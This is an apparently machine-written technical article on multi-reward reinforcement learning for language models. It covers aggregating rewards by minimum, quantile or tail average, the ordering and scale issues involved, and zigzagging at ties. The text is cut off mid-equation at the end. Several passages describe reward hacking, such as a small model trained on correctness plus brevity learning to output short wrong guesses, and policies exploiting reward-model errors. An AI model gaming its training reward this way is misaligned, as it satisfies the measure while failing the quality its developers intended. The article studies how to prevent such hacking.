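# Training a policy on the minimum or a quantile of several rewards: optimization dynamics and reward hacking

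## What it means to train on the lowest of several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For large language models, the outputs are written responses to prompts, and developers increasingly want several things from a response, such as a correct answer, a fixed format and a length under a certain limit. Each of these gets its own reward, but the algorithm needs a single number. *GDPO* (2026) notes that the usual practice is to add the rewards. Some designers instead train on the lowest score, or on one near the lowest, so that a high score on one faulty or easy reward cannot make up for low scores on the others.

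### How a score changes a model

The policy is the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is usually the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole response $y$, so the policy is a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses.

Some rewards come from a program that runs a set of tests or compares a final answer with the known one. Where no program can judge the response, a reward model takes over. This is typically a language model with an extra output layer that gives one number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on comparisons: pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one marked. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

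$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the marked preferences are as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. That is harmless with one reward model. It matters once someone asks which of two reward models gave the lower score, because each has its own arbitrary zero.

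The score then reaches the policy through a policy gradient update. The policy generates a response, the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$ from its reward, and the weights $\theta$ move by

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ more likely. The first factor, the advantage, sets how far they move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, so the update makes responses that beat the baseline more probable and those that fall short less probable. The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. Because the reward enters only as a number, a designer can use any combination of scores, including the minimum, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

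Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four earn 0, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. DeepSeekMath samples 64 responses per question, which makes such a tie less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline instead of using the mean. Both algorithms cap how much one update can gain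 by changing the probability of a response.

Most training from human preferences adds a further brake, the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. With a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

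A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can optimize the reward. Lambert reports that many developers who use automatically checked rewards to train models to reason now turn the KL penalty off. If a policy trained on the minimum reward under a strong KL penalty shows little reward hacking, the penalty may be the main reason, rather than the way the rewards were combined.

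### Mean, minimum, quantile and tail average

Suppose five rewards, each on a scale from 0 to 1, score one response at 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An aggregate reward turns these scores into the single number that the policy is trained on.

The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1. The quantile at level $q$ is the score in position $qK$, rounded up to a whole number, when the $K$ scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With five scores, the 40% quantile is the second lowest, 0.5, and the median, or 50% quantile, is the third lowest, 0.7. The tail average is the mean of a chosen share of the scores, starting from the lowest. For the lowest 40%, it is the mean of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. Financial economists call the tail average conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

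A second response shows how these choices come apart.

| Aggregate | First response: 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Second response: 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 40% quantile | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tail average, lowest 40% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Training on the mean favors the first response, and training on the minimum favors the second. The 40% quantile is the same for both because it doesn't depend on how bad the lowest score is. The tail average does depend on it, but less strongly than the minimum does.

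The minimum is the lowest quantile. Rostek (2010) used this fact to group the cautious rule of maximizing the worst outcome with less cautious rules that maximize a higher quantile. Rostek studied a person choosing under uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies if the five rewards are treated as five equally likely outcomes. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that picks at random from the top share of its possible actions, which is different from taking a quantile over rewards.

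The active reward is the one that sets the value of the minimum or quantile. In the first response, the reward that gave 0.1 is active under the minimum, so a small gain on any other reward does not change the aggregate. Under the mean, a gain of 0.1 on any of the five rewards adds 0.02 to the aggregate. The active reward can differ between responses and can change as the policy improves. Either change is called switching.

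### Why take the lowest score

A response's minimum reward is high only if all its rewards are high. For this reason, *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with several required properties, treats the minimum as a logical AND. The two are identical for pass-or-fail checks, where the minimum is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

When a policy is trained on the mean of several rewards, strong performance on one objective, such as correctness, can make up for a serious failure on another, such as safety or formatting. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls this "constraint neglect". *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. A small policy was trained to fill the blanks in a short program that labels multiples of 3 with one word, multiples of 11 with another, and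 multiples of both with the two words joined. Each program was checked on every whole number from 1 to 60, of which only 33 tests the joined label, and the reward was the share of checks passed. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy passed 98.07% of checks on average, but its chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%. If the reward had been the minimum over the 60 checks, almost all of the trained policy's programs would have scored zero.

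The minimum would also have given zero to every other incomplete program, however good. When Yamashita and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed everything, the policy never reached a 90% chance of writing a correct one, even after 512,000 samples. So a reward strict enough to expose a neglected requirement can also remove the partial credit that would help a policy learn to meet it.

### Several estimates of one quality, or several requirements

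Researchers take the minimum over rewards for two quite different purposes, and evidence about one does not automatically bear on the other.

In the first, the rewards are repeated estimates of the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical preference data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The policy's reward for a response was then either the mean of the five scores or the lowest,

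$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_i R_i(x,y).$$

They argue for the minimum because it does not overrate a response as long as at least one of the five reward models does not. The mean can still overrate the response, since one model with a large error can pull it up. In their experiments, using the minimum reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors, although PPO also needed a small KL penalty to stop it. Among later papers that use the same kind of ensemble, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) includes the median among its aggregates, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds a worst-case reward from several learned estimates.

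The weak point of the argument is its assumption that at least one estimate is sound. Five models trained on the same data may all overrate the same response, in which case the minimum overrates it too. An error common to all the rewards on the same response is a shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) stresses that using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee that the errors training finds will differ.

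In the second use, the rewards measure different requirements. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) combine correctness with brevity in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Montero and colleagues grade answers to medical and scientific questions on 5 to 17 criteria, depending on the question. Two scores can differ here without either being wrong, since a long, correct answer should score high on correctness and low on brevity. Taking the minimum is then the designer's decision to let the worst-met requirement set the reward, and no longer a way to estimate anything.

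This difference affects how to interpret a low score. When five models estimate the same quality and four of them rate a response highly, the fifth may be wrong, and taking the minimum trains the policy on its error. When the fifth score is for safety, the low value may be the information the designer wanted. Adding a sixth requirement also changes the goal, but adding a sixth estimate of the same quality does not. Success is easier to judge when all the rewards estimate one quality, because one trusted measure of it is enough. With several requirements, someone has to decide how much each one matters before anyone can say whether the policy has improved.

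### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that fail to improve, or even worsen, the quality it is meant to measure. Li and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, has to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model works through the problem in 205 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) and gives the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of correctness and a brevity reward, which gives one point to any response under 200 tokens, it writes 8 tokens and gives the wrong answer, 1.

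The sum gives both responses one point. A bare guess gets its point every time, while a worked solution gets one only if the working succeeds, so training shifts the policy towards guessing. Neither reward is faulty by itself. The minimum would give zero to the short wrong answer, and to that extent it blocks this hack. But it would also give zero to the correct answer, which at 205 tokens is slightly too long.

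Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average training reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The training reward is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi'),$$

so that moving from the first to the second looks like progress and is in fact a loss. The condition is very easy to meet. Over the set of all possible policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can avoid it only if one of them is constant. A minimum of imperfect rewards is still an imperfect reward, and no way of combining scores will make it unhackable in this sense. What a designer can hope for is that training does not find the bad policies, or finds them late.

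In practice, researchers can't measure the true reward, so they look for hacking with a held-out scorer, an evaluator not used in training. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the held-out scorer, while the reward models used to train the policy had at most 1.3 billion. Typically, both scores rise at first, then the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls. Coste and colleagues, like many others, call this pattern overoptimization.

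How much the minimum helps depends first on how often the active (lowest) reward changes. If one reward is lowest on nearly every response, training on the minimum is close to training on that reward alone, and the others matter little until it improves. If the active reward changes constantly, successive updates may push the policy in different directions. It is an open question how much noise this adds, or how often it leaves a group of responses with no usable signal. A smooth substitute such as softmin, which gives every reward some weight, might steady training, but it also lets a high score partly make up for a low one. It is also an open question whether the minimum prevents reward hacking, only delays it, or shifts it to errors that all the rewards share.

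## Setting up the objective: where the minimum is taken and on what scale

A policy produces many responses, and each response gets several rewards. To combine these rewards into one objective, a designer averages over responses and takes a minimum over rewards, and the result depends on which is done first. It also depends on each reward's zero point, because a minimum, unlike a sum, compares the rewards with one another.

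### Before or after averaging

With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the per-response minimum is

$$J_{\text{resp}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i r_i(x,y)\right]$$

and the minimum of averages is

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \min_i \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(x,y)\right],$$

where both expectations run over prompts and over the policy's responses.

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses. Two rewards score response A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.4, 0.4), and the policy gives them with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. The lowest reward is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so

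$$J_{\text{resp}} = 0.4\,p_C.$$

The best policy under this objective always gives C and is worth 0.4. The two averages are $p_A + 0.4\,p_C$ and $p_B + 0.4\,p_C$, so

$$J_{\text{avg}} = 0.4\,p_C + \min(p_A, p_B).$$

For any $p_C$, the policy does best here by splitting the remaining probability equally between A and B. The objective is then $0.5 - 0.1\,p_C$, which is highest when $p_C = 0$. The best policy now produces A and B half the time each and scores 0.5. Every response it produces fails one requirement completely, so the per-response minimum is always 0.

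This kind of conflict is well known in reinforcement learning with several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that collects more of both rewards on average than another policy but earns a combined score of zero in every episode. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An equal mix of the two lopsided actions averages 1.5 on each reward and beats the balanced action, but either lopsided action alone averages 0 on one of the rewards.

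The per-response minimum can never exceed the minimum of averages. On any response, the lowest reward is no higher than $r_i$, whichever $i$ one picks. Averaging over responses preserves the inequality, so $\mathbb{E}[\min_j r_j] \le \mathbb{E}[r_i]$ for every $i$. Since this holds for the reward with the smallest average too,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j r_j\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\left[r_i\right].$$

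The two sides are equal only if the reward with the lowest average is also lowest, or tied for lowest, on every response the policy gives. A large gap means the policy fails different requirements on different responses. The gap is 0.5 for the equal mix of A and B and zero for a policy that always gives C.

An algorithm estimates the averages from a limited number of responses, so its estimate of the lowest average tends to be too low. For the equal mix of A and B, the true value is 0.5, but the estimate is always 0 with one response and averages 0.25 with two, about 0.31 with four, and about 0.45 with 64. Computing the averages within small groups therefore means optimizing something partway between the two objectives.

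### Which order fits which purpose

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) connects the choice between averaging rewards before combining them and combining them before averaging to how people experience the results. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay, so averaging first makes sense. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome, so the rewards should be combined for each outcome before averaging. Researchers call the first order "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". With a weighted sum, both orders lead to the same policies (*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2021), so designers who are used to adding rewards may never have had to choose.

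The per-response minimum is the natural choice for requirements that every answer should meet, because one user's safe but useless answer does nothing for another user who receives an unsafe one. The minimum of averages makes more sense when each reward represents a group of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward model for each group of users with similar preferences. At each iteration, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and runs a PPO update on that group's reward. A response may then please one group and not another, as long as no group does badly overall.

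A designer can enforce some requirements in every case and others only in total or on average. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers who handle toxic substances, who can be harmed by a high dose in one day, by the total over a month or by the long-run average. They argue that training methods should be able to handle all three at once. A language-model developer might similarly require safety in every response but constrain only the average length.

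The case for the per-response minimum is stronger when the rewards are several estimates of one quality. Suppose the two scores in the example come from two reward models, and that A and B are both worthless. The first model overrates A, and the second overrates B. The equal mix gets 0.5 from the minimum of averages, so a policy can exploit both models by alternating between their errors. The per-response minimum gives it 0. The argument of Coste and colleagues requires at least one model that does not overrate. With the per-response minimum, this can be a different model for each response, but with the minimum of averages, a single model must not overrate the policy as a whole.

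In tasks with many steps, a designer can also take the minimum at each step. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had to choose between this and a minimum over the whole task. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as a complete statement of it. In their main test, a simulated robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target, and its designer wrote the reward without thinking of lava. Many reward functions fit that evidence equally well but disagree about lava. The robot draws a sample of them and looks for a route $\xi$ that scores well on the worst one. It can apply the minimum to the route's total or to each step:

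$$\max_\xi \min_i \sum_{s_t \in \xi} r_i(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i r_i(s_t).$$

Taking the minimum at each step is more cautious than taking it over the whole route, because a different reward can be lowest at each step. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because they used a limited sample of reward functions. With a per-step minimum, each dangerous type of terrain needs a low reward from only one sampled function, whereas a minimum over the whole route needs a single function that gives all of them low rewards. The two versions are the same for a language model that receives all its rewards at the end of a response.

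### Where the objective stops being smooth

Training on a minimum doesn't necessarily mean optimizing a function with kinks (abrupt changes in slope), even though $\min(a, b)$ has one where $a = b$.

Consider the per-response minimum, and write $m(x,y)$ for the lowest reward of a response. As long as the scorers don't change, $m$ is a fixed number attached to each response, just like any other reward. For a single prompt,

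$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{resp}} = \sum_y m(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[m(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the policy's probabilities. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), this formula holds whenever those probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$, even if the reward is not continuous. The reward can therefore be a pass-or-fail check or the minimum of twenty such checks. In the example, $J_{\text{resp}}$ is $0.4\,p_C$, which is linear in $p_C$. The active reward may still differ between responses, which can make the updates noisier but doesn't put a kink in the objective.

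The minimum of averages is different because the averages change with the policy. Take a policy that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Then

$$J_{\text{avg}} = \min(p,\, 1-p),$$

which rises with slope 1 up to $p = 0.5$ and falls with slope 1 after it. The kink is exactly at the best policy. The slope doesn't shrink as training approaches that point, so a fixed step size makes the policy overshoot and zigzag around it. This is a common situation: whenever improving one average costs another, the best compromise tends to be a point where they are tied. Park and colleagues describe the solution for two rewards as lying on the line where both averages are equal.

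*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no fixed reward can rank policies the same way as the minimum of averages. The only exception is when one of the rewards has the lowest average under every policy, which makes the others irrelevant. In the example, A and B each score 0 under the minimum of averages, and an equal mix of them scores 0.5. A fixed reward can't reproduce this, because it gives the mix the average of A's and B's scores, which can't be higher than both. To train on the minimum of averages, a developer has to keep changing the reward as the averages move. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by switching to whichever group is currently worst off, and other max-min algorithms adjust a set of weights.

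Kinks also matter when the training algorithm differentiates the reward itself. In robot control, for instance, actions are often continuous, and the policy can compute an action as a smooth function $a_\theta(z)$ of random noise $z$. The algorithm can then use the slope of the reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(a_\theta(z)) = \nabla_a r(a)\,\nabla_\theta a_\theta(z),$$

to find out how the action should change. This is a pathwise gradient. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) prefers it to the ordinary policy gradient because it is less noisy. The original *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) trains two critics, networks that predict how much reward will follow an action, and uses the lower prediction to update the policy. Its purpose is to counter overestimation, so the two critics are estimates of one quality. Each update follows the slope of the lower critic, and that slope jumps wherever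 the critics' predictions cross.

These jumps do not make the method invalid. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) points out that a pathwise gradient is valid if the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as the minimum of two smooth critics is. Averaging over noisy actions also smooths the kink. If the reward is $\min(a, -a)$ and the action is $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise, the expected reward is a smooth function of $\theta$, although its peak gets sharper as the noise shrinks. Pass-or-fail checks are less suited to pathwise gradients because their slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives the policy no signal to learn from.

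### How an arbitrary zero picks the active reward

The per-response minimum is easy to optimize, but it may not be the objective the designer intended. Suppose two reward models estimate the same quality and score three responses, D, E and F, to one prompt. The last two columns of the table show the effect of lowering all of the second model's scores by 2 points.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Model 2, lowered by 2 | Minimum |
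|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Before the shift, the minimum is highest for F, which both models score fairly well. After the shift, Model 2 gives the lower score on every response, so the minimum is highest for E, the response Model 2 scores highest. Subtracting a baseline removes the 2 points, but the policy still gets the same update as it would from Model 2 alone. This happens whenever the shift is larger than the most by which Model 2 had outscored Model 1 on any response, which here was 0.5.

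Training a preference-based reward model does not prevent such a shift, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary. It compares only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can be a different number $C(x)$ for each prompt $x$. *Helping or Herding?* warns that the minimum and median of an ensemble are "meaningless" if its models use different constants. The mean is safer because the constants shift all responses to a prompt by the same amount, and a baseline computed for each prompt cancels them.

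Because the constant can differ between prompts, the problem is easy to miss. Model 1 might give the lower reward for every response to half the prompts, and Model 2 for every response to the other half. Only one model would then affect the policy on each prompt, and which one would depend on an arbitrary constant. But across the whole dataset, each model would be active half the time, which looks healthy in a log. A useful log records, for each prompt, how often the active reward differs between responses.

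Averaging first does not solve this, because it merges each model's constants into one offset that can still determine which average is lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues fit their groups' reward models separately with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the algorithm as they list it has no step that aligns the zeros. An offset may therefore partly determine which group the algorithm treats as worst off.

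Rewards for different requirements can also be on different scales. If one reward ranges from −1 to 1 and another from −10 to 10, the wider one sets the minimum on every response it scores below −1. Differences between its scores in that range can also be much larger than any the narrower reward can produce, so it dominates the updates. Pass-or-fail checks share a scale, but their thresholds determine how demanding each requirement is.

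### Putting rewards on a common scale

**Subtracting a reference score.** The most direct way to remove the constant is to score a reference response to the same prompt and subtract the result:

$$\tilde r_i(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - r_i(x, y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Both terms contain $C(x)$, so it cancels. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this step before they apply a curve that flattens high scores and add the results. They don't take a minimum, but they still need the reference because any non-linear transformation is also sensitive to $C(x)$. For harmlessness, their reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, a refusal would be too easy to beat, so they sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and use the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference.

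The choice of reference implicitly weights the rewards. Wang and colleagues observe that lowering one reward's reference shifts the optimization towards the other reward. To put more emphasis on helpfulness, they raised its reference from the median to the 75th percentile. With a minimum, too, a reward with a high reference is the lowest more often. A reference that is far too high or too low brings back the original problem of one reward being lowest on every response. Using the same constant for all prompts doesn't help either. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference, their method did worse than the untransformed reward.

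The reference also becomes the policy's default, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found with their robot. Suppose two possible reward functions score one action at 3 and 1 and another at 2 and 2. If the second action is the reference, subtracting its scores leaves the first with 1 and −1. The first action's minimum is then −1, so the second wins with 0. If the first action is the reference, the second gets −1 and 1, so the first wins. The reference always scores 0, so it wins whenever the rewards disagree about which action is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references: the robot's starting position, its average behavior in training, and a measure of how much reward all possible routes offer. Average training behavior worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and the researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

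If all the reward models in an ensemble use a refusal as their reference, the refusal scores 0, and any answer that even one model rates below the refusal scores less than 0. Disagreement between the models then pushes the policy towards refusing, which can be a serious side effect for a language model. A reference score can also be wrong. If a model overrates the reference response, it underrates every other response to that prompt by the same amount.

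**Fixing the zero during reward-model training.** *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty to the reward model's training objective,

$$\eta\,\left(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\right)^2,$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and the rejected response. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite values, so zero ends up near the midpoint of a typical pair. This costs nothing during policy training. However, the midpoint depends on the responses in the data. Models trained on the same pairs should get similar zeros, but a safety model and a helpfulness model trained on different pairs need not. The penalty also acts only on the training pairs, and the policy may later produce very different responses. Reward models trained on individual ratings, such as toxicity labels, have no free constant and don't need the penalty.

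Another option is to standardize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing these statistics once over a whole dataset gives the rewards the same average and spread, but the per-prompt constants remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* makes this point about calibration in general, and recommends computing the statistics on data not used for training or evaluation.

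Standardizing within the group of responses to each prompt removes the constants, but it also removes the absolute level. If all the responses in a group are unsafe, their standardized safety scores average zero, and the least unsafe one gets a positive score. Standardizing also magnifies trivial differences. Safety scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 become 1.73 and three times −0.58, the same as one pass and three failures. It also makes the minimum of averages useless as an objective, because each reward's standardized scores average zero in every group whatever the policy does. To use the minimum of averages, the mean and standard deviation must be fixed in advance.

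Calibration uses held-out data to convert each reward's raw score into an estimate of a shared quantity, such as the probability that a human reviewer would accept the response. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* suggests isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never decreases, so a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated one. Replacing scores with ranks is not enough, because a response at the 30th percentile for both safety and brevity may be dangerous but only slightly too long.

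Calibration is the best of these remedies for comparing different requirements because it gives the scores a meaning. But it needs labeled examples, and someone has to decide which levels of safety and brevity are equally acceptable. A single curve for all prompts also leaves the per-prompt constants in place, so scores from preference-trained reward models need a reference score subtracted first. The curve is reliable only for responses like those in the calibration data, and a policy moves away from these during training, particularly if it is learning to exploit a scorer.

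When several reward models are trained on preferences to measure the same quality, subtracting each model's score for the same reference response is probably the best starting point, because it removes exactly what the training data leave undetermined. But a good scale doesn't guarantee a good result. *Helping or Herding?* used the training penalty and still found the minimum worse than the other aggregates it tried.

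### Checklist

- Decide whether each requirement must hold at every step, in every response or only on average. For several estimates of one quality, take the minimum per response.
- Check whether the algorithm uses only the reward's value or also its slope. If it uses the slope, pass-or-fail rewards won't work.
- Write down what a score of zero means for each reward, and make sure it means the same thing on every prompt.
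- If there is a reference response, ask whether it would be an acceptable default when the rewards disagree.
- Compare the spread of the rewards as well as their zeros.
- Fix the offsets and scales before training, and check them again on the policy's later responses.
- For each prompt, log which reward is active on each response.

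## How the lowest reward changes during training

Training on a minimum raises whichever reward is lowest, so another reward eventually becomes the lowest. Under the per-response minimum, this change is gradual because different responses can have different lowest rewards. Under the minimum of averages, training raises only the reward with the lowest average (except at an exact tie) and switches abruptly when another reward becomes the lowest.

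### Gradual drift and sudden jumps

Return to the policy that gives response A, scored (1, 0), with probability $p$ and response B, scored (0, 1), otherwise. Reward 2 is lowest on A and reward 1 is lowest on B. A reward's active share is the probability that it is the lowest on a response from the policy:

$$s_i(\pi) = P\left(r_i(x,y) = \min_j r_j(x,y)\right).$$

Here $s_2 = p$ and $s_1 = 1 - p$. If an update moves $p$ from 0.49 to 0.51, reward 2's active share goes from 49% to 51%. Under the minimum of averages, the same update changes the active reward from reward 1 to reward 2 and reverses the direction of training.

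As long as the scorers don't change, the lowest reward on a given response stays the same, so active shares drift only as the probabilities of the responses change. By Pinsker's inequality, an update that moves the policy by a KL divergence of $D$ over whole responses changes any active share by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is about 7 percentage points for $D = 0.01$.

The shares can still jump if the set of rewards changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies training in rounds. Each round collects new preference data, trains a new reward model and then trains the policy. One option is to score each response by the minimum over all the reward models so far. Adding a model can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. If the newest model gives the lowest score on nearly every response, it may penalize errors that the older ones don't, or its scores may be lower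 overall because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

### The balance condition at a tie

When one average is clearly the lowest, the gradient of the minimum of averages is that reward's gradient. At a tie there is usually no single gradient, and optimizers use a subgradient instead. For a concave function $g$, one that never curves upwards, a vector $v$ is a subgradient at $\theta$ if

$$g(\theta') \le g(\theta) + v \cdot (\theta' - \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta'.$$

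In one dimension, this means that a straight line with slope $v$ touches the graph at $\theta$ and never passes below it. Some textbooks call $v$ a supergradient when the function is concave. If the averages are smooth and concave, the subgradients of their minimum at a tie are the gradients of the tied rewards and all weighted averages of those gradients.

A step along a subgradient can lower the minimum reward. For example, when two conflicting rewards are tied, a step along one reward's gradient raises that reward but lowers the other, and therefore lowers the minimum.

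The policy can be at its best only if the gradients of the lowest rewards cancel. This is the balance condition: there are weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, with $w_i = 0$ for every reward above the minimum, such that

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla J_i(\theta) = 0,$$

where $J_i$ is the average of reward $i$. When it holds, no small change to the policy can improve all the tied rewards at once, at least to a first approximation. If the averages are concave, the condition also guarantees that the policy is optimal. For a neural network it guarantees much less, just as a zero gradient does in ordinary training.

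*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser version, Pareto stationarity, in which any objective may have a positive weight. The paper studies the min-max counterpart of a max-min problem, in which the optimizer minimizes the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its ideal value. Most of the literature on switching calls this Tchebycheff scalarization.

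The rewards don't have to be equal at the optimum. In *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the conditions under which all the weighted objectives are equal at the optimum. One condition is that some solution makes them equal. Suppose the safety reward can't average more than 0.6 under any policy, while the format reward never averages less than 0.9. Safety is then the active (lowest) reward throughout training and has a balancing weight of 1, so the balance condition requires only that its own gradient be zero.

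### A worked example of zigzagging

Let one parameter $t$ control two averages,

$$J_1 = t, \qquad J_2 = 1 - 2t.$$

The two rewards are equal at $t = 1/3$, where their minimum is also highest. Their gradients are 1 and −2, so the balancing weights, which satisfy $w_1 \cdot 1 + w_2 \cdot (-2) = 0$, are 2/3 and 1/3. Training starts at $t = 0$, and each step adds 0.05 times the gradient of the active reward to $t$.

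| Step | $t$ | $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Active reward | Change in $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.10 |

Reward 1 is active for the first seven steps, and then the run settles into the cycle 0.35, 0.25, 0.30, never reaching 1/3. The minimum averages 0.283 over the cycle, below the best possible value of 0.333.

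Within the cycle, reward 1 is active on two steps out of three, which equals its balancing weight. The two match because the steps must nearly cancel for $t$ to stay close to 1/3. After $n_1$ steps on reward 1 and $n_2$ on reward 2, $t$ has moved by $0.05\,(n_1 - 2n_2)$, so $n_1$ has to stay close to $2n_2$. The reward with the gentler slope gets more of the steps because each of its steps moves $t$ less.

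With a step size of 0.005, the cycle becomes 0.335, 0.325, 0.330. The swings are a tenth as wide and the minimum averages 0.328, but the active reward still changes twice in every three steps, so frequent switching alone doesn't indicate instability. However, the run now needs 67 steps to cross the tie instead of 7.

The slowdown is worse in harder problems. Lin and colleagues cite the standard worst-case results for convex optimization, in which reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with subgradients and $1/\epsilon$ steps with ordinary gradients on a smooth function. Cutting the error to a tenth thus takes about 100 times as many steps with subgradients and 10 times as many with ordinary gradients.

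It might seem simpler to work out the balancing weights and train on a fixed weighted sum. But in the example that sum is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,t + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - 2t) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

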